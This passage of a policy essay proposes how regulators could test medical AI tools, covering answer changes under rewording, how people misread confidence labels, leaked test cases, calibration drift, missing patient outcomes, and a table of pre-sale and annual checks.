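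Some rewrites may have accidentally changed the medical facts, so Gourabathina and colleagues reanalyzed only the cases where most doctors gave the same recommendation for both versions. The doctors' average score changed by less than one point, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13. Most of the models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the doctors. These models are also older, but the comparison with doctors is worth copying.

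A regulator that measures only accuracy can miss this instability. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) found that rewording left the accuracy of four pathology systems unchanged but altered 8% to 23% of their answers. A better measure is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the answer changes. A language model may also change its answer when asked the same thing twice in the same words, so the regulator should subtract the flip rate for identical repeats from the flip rate for rewording.

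*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) compared the effects of rewording and repeating cases for three frontier models. Rewording changed fewer than 9% of decisions, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 3% that changed on repeats. The answers did change when the researchers reversed the values in a case, such as which treatment the patient preferred, so the test could detect a difference. This is encouraging, though the cases concerned value judgements rather than missed diseases.

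Someone has to check that each rewrite keeps the original meaning. Alkaeed and colleagues point out that software that measures sentence similarity may give "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" a high score. They filtered their rewrites with a program that checks whether the original and the rewrite imply each other, then had an AI model and a clinical expert review them.

The regulator should also keep the rewrites secret. In *RetiJev* (2026), a small eye-disease model trained on standard wording scored 99.6% on that wording and 78.1% on rewrites from an unfamiliar program. Adding one rewrite per case to its training raised its score on those rewrites to 97.4%. Developers can therefore make a tool more stable with a simple change to its training, but a developer who knew the regulator's rewrites could train on those alone.

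Patients also put their own theories into questions. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave models identical medical evidence and found that phrasing the question positively or negatively could shift the answer. Persistent persuasion in longer conversations made the answers less consistent. A regulator's test cases should therefore include Anna's belief that she has strained a muscle, and some conversations as long as Scott Winters's.

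### What people think "85% confident" means

A true statement of uncertainty can still fail to inform a patient who misreads it. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people about confidence labels on a chatbot's answers. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, and one thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer for her.

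Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, physics or a blood-pressure drug. People rated the accuracy of answers marked as high-confidence (such as "85%") at 3.77 out of 5, only slightly above the 3.62 they gave answers marked as low-confidence (such as "30%"). They were also poor at spotting errors themselves, rating correct answers only slightly above incorrect ones. Some of the incorrect answers recommended starting the drug at five times the right dose.

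Hedging in words may be even easier to miss. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people to judge 15 chatbot answers about common symptoms. One reply to someone with a headache and disturbed vision was wrong and supposedly tentative, beginning "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration". More than a third of participants thought it was accurate. Participants tended to rate answers as confident whether or not the wording was tentative. Between 50% and 89% said they would seek a second opinion after answers with a disclaimer, and the range was similar for answers without one. The answers differed in several ways, so the survey can't isolate the effect of a disclaimer, but it gives regulators no reason to rely on disclaimers.

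Some displays of uncertainty may backfire. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedging made people accept fewer answers without improving their own accuracy. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), showing uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more, and another display led them to check less for themselves. Clinicians in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* mixed up the terms "confidence" and "uncertainty" but understood both when they saw them on a plot.

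A regulator should therefore test what people do. It could randomise volunteers to see a tool's answer with or without its statement of uncertainty, using some cases that need urgent care and some that don't. If the statement is good, more people would go to hospital in the urgent cases, without many more going in the others. A similar trial with doctors could measure how often they order the right test or pass the warning on. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* randomised adults in the United States and Norway to six versions of a health message and tested their understanding, a design that a regulator could use as a template.

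To test disclosure, a regulator needs to do more than ask patients how they feel. In *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care*, a structured explanation of AI's limits made surgical patients less uncertain about AI and more trusting of their clinical team. This is a benefit, but a patient could feel better informed and still not know when to call an ambulance.

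### How a bad tool could pass, or a good one go wrong

Developers might train on leaked test cases. Wu and colleagues kept some of their NOHARM cases private, then had two models memorise the public ones. Both models got near-perfect scores on the public cases but not on the private ones, so a large gap between the two scores is a good sign of a leak. None of the other models they evaluated showed such a gap.

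A developer might also submit a better system than the one it sells. When Wu and colleagues tested some clinical AI products by hand, they scored lower than the same systems did in automated tests. The tests took place on different dates, which may explain part of the gap. A regulator should still buy the product and test it the way a patient would use it, with memory on and the standard settings.

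Even an honest result can go out of date. Boie and colleagues warn that calibration may drift as developers change their models. It can also drift when the patients change. Suppose the hypothetical chest-pain tool moves to a hospital where 20% of patients with chest pain are having a heart attack instead of 10%. Even if it still misses only one heart attack in ten, the risk in its lowest group rises from 2% to about 4.4%, because there are more heart attacks to miss. The unchanged software would still display 2%.

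Missing outcomes are harder to handle. Patients who go home with a low score may have no further tests, and some will go to another hospital. Suppose researchers trace 3,600 of the 4,000 patients and find 55 heart attacks, which supports the 2% ceiling for that group. Just 11 heart attacks among the other 400 would make the overall result inconclusive. The regulator should require developers to report how many patients they lost track of and how much plausible outcomes among those patients could change the result. Among high-risk patients, treatment may prevent the heart attack that the tool predicted and make a correct warning look like a false alarm.

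### A proposal for testing

The following scheme is a proposal, not a description of what any regulator does now. The pass marks are starting points for consultation.

| When | What to test | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Before sale | Any stated risk or ceiling | The data support it overall and in subgroups named in advance; otherwise the screen says the tool is untested for that group |
| Before sale | Refusals | The developer publishes the full curve of risk against coverage, and who gets refused |
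| Before sale | Dangerous alternatives | At least 150 secret cases per disease, with no omissions, or more cases with a few; a limit on false alarms |
| Before sale | Rewording | Answers change little more often than they do on plain repeats |
| Before sale | Understanding | A randomised test shows that more people act correctly when they see the statement |
| Every year after sale | Real outcomes | The deployer compares expected and observed events; the developer pools the results |
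| Every year after sale | Records | An auditor checks whether the tool's doubts reached the notes and the patient |

The annual audit would resemble mammography's but would have to include patients the tool called low-risk. The tool would be retested after a new model version, a changed threshold, a new language or patient group, a jump in refusals, or a count of events inconsistent with the stated risk. For a minor update, the developer could rerun the secret cases automatically under the regulator's supervision. A new follow-up study would be necessary only if the answers or risk estimates changed more than they do when the same cases are rerun without an update.

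A regulator need not take a tool off the market for failing a test. The developer in the worked example could replace "at most 2%" with "at most 4%", which the data support for all 4,000 patients taken together, and state a higher figure for patients with diabetes. Doctors and patients could then decide whether 4% is low enough for the patient to go home. If the tool leaves out heart attacks when it should name them, new wording on the label is not enough, and the regulator should stop its use for chest pain until the developer fixes it.

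### Costs and objections

Following patients would be the largest expense. The hypothetical chest-pain tool puts half of patients in its lowest-risk group, so finding 1,000 lowest-risk patients takes about 2,000 patients with chest pain. Finding 1,000 within a subgroup that makes up a tenth of patients takes about 20,000. Few small companies could manage this alone, and a rule that only large companies can meet would reduce competition. A publicly funded set of shared hospital records would help, with the regulator holding back some of the records for tests.

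Good written cases are also expensive to produce. NOHARM used 29 doctors and 12,747 ratings to cover 100 cases. Testing people's understanding can be much cheaper. Denecke and Gabarron, for example, spent 1,500 Swiss francs recruiting participants. A test that followed real patients' decisions would cost far more.

Developers could object that nobody tests doctors this way. Dr Bullis, for example, never had to show how many strokes she missed when relying on a stethoscope. The objection has some force for omissions and rewording, where doctors' own results would be a fair benchmark, but less for a printed percentage, because a developer that chooses to display "2%" is making a claim it can check.

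Delay is a more serious objection, because a tool that catches heart attacks could save lives during the year its developer spends following patients. A regulator could allow provisional use if the screen shows the range the evidence supports so far and the hospital follows every patient. With 150 patients and no heart attacks, the screen could show "at most 2%". With 50, it would have to show "at most 6%", which might persuade some hospitals to wait.

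The scheme fits general chatbots least well, because their developers usually don't learn what happened to the people who asked. Regulators could test these chatbots mainly on written cases and ask companies to follow a sample of consenting users for 30 days. Those volunteers may differ from other users, and the people harmed most may never reply. Regulators would also need the legal power to require this, since some clinical software falls outside device regulation, and a company can describe its chatbot as a source of general information.
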